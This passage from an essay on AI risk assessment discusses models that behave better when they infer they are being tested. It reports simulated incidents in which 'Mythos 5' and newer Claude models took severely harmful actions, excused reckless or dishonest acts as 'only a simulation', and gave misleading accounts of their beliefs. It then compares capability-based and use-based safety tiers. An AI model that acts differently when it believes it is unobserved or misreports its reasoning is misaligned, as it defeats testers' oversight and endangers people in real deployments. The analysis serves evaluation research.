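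Anthropic measured the effect in 2026 by recreating the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in roughly 30%. In every one of the newer models' harmful runs, the model had first stated that the environment was simulated. The 30% is hard to interpret because those statements were correct. The newer models might behave well on a real network, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated too.

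A little arithmetic shows how far a test result can be from the rate in service. Let *t* be the rate of harmful behaviour when a model infers a test and *r* the rate when it takes the setting for real. If it infers a test in a share *a* of test runs and a share *b* of real ones, then

measured rate = a × t + (1 − a) × r

rate in service = b × t + (1 − b) × r

Suppose a model commits a harmful act in one of every 10,000 runs it classifies as tests, and in one of every 100 other runs. If it classifies 90% of test runs and 5% of real runs as tests, testers will measure harmful acts in 0.11% of runs, while the true rate in service will be 0.95%, almost nine times higher.

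The newer Claude models may have the opposite pattern. If they inferred a simulation in 90% of runs and never did harm otherwise, a measured rate of 30% implies a rate of one in three whenever they make that inference. A 5% share of mistaken inferences in service would then produce harm in about 1.7% of similar tasks. All of that harm would come from models that wrongly believe nothing is real, as the original incidents seemed to. (The shares of 90% and 5% are invented, and the task has no legitimate solution, so ordinary use should be far safer.)

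Failure-free testing has the same problem. To support a claim of less than one harmful act per 1,000 runs that the model treats as real, a tester needs 3,000 such runs with no harmful act. If the model treats nine out of ten runs as possible tests, the tester needs 30,000 runs and has to know which ones the model treated as real.

Sorting the runs is difficult because a model's statements about its surroundings are poor evidence of what it has inferred. Anthropic at first accepted the models' claims that they believed they were in a simulation, and later regretted doing so. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The original instance was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

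A better method is to rerun a transcript from a chosen point with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An assessor could ask for the same experiment on any agent, with the task held fixed, the evidence that the setting is real varied, and the rate of harmful actions reported for each version. If the rate barely changes, results from the test domain deserve more weight.

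Training may make the problem worse. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore tend to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, a small share of a very large number, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated.

Evidence from real use can fill part of the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours of an earlier model emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour review. It argues for staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. For an agent, the early stages should use a narrow autonomy envelope, because a model that mistakes its first real job for a test can do less damage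 if it can't send anything.

### Capability or use

Capability-based tiers depend on what a model can do for anyone who has access to it. The main reason for using them is that some people who want dangerous help from a model will not disclose their intended use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protection against theft of the model and narrow blocks on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold for those measures, and it did not base the decision on any customer's ODD.

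Capability tiers also cover uses that people innocently failed to declare. A nurse might paste a patient's question into a letter-drafting tool and read out the answer. An agent may find a route to the internet that its operator didn't know existed. In both cases, an assessment of the declared use is a poor guide to the actual risk, and the model's general abilities and tendencies are a better one.

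Capability thresholds are hard to define and easy to revise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states in its report that its models may give such actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a model that might have met the old threshold can now fall below the new one without being any less capable.

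Khlaaf's objection to capability tiers is more fundamental. A capability tier is no use to the clinic, because both of its tools run on the same model and would be in the same tier. It can even be misleading. An old, small model would be in the lowest tier because it could hardly help anyone build a weapon, but it would probably get more doses wrong. She also insists that a system can do exactly what its developer intended and still harm somebody, so an assessor has to look at the particular people and setting.

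Her framework can include attackers, since she counts a threat as a kind of hazard. For example, an assessor of the medication tool could list a hacker who alters patient records. This covers attacks on a declared use, but not a person with an ordinary account who asks for help with a pathogen. No assessment exists for that use because only the attacker intends it.

A system therefore needs separate tiers for capability and use. Taking the higher of the two, as SORA does with its ground and air classes, would be a mistake because strong protection against weapons misuse does not make a dose correct, and a pharmacist's careful checks do not prevent misuse of a stolen model. The capability tier should determine the safeguards on access to the model, which the provider is best placed to enforce. The use tier should determine the evidence for each deployment, some of which only the clinic can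 collect, such as whether anyone reads the letters. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over later access, so it has to assess the model's capability before release.
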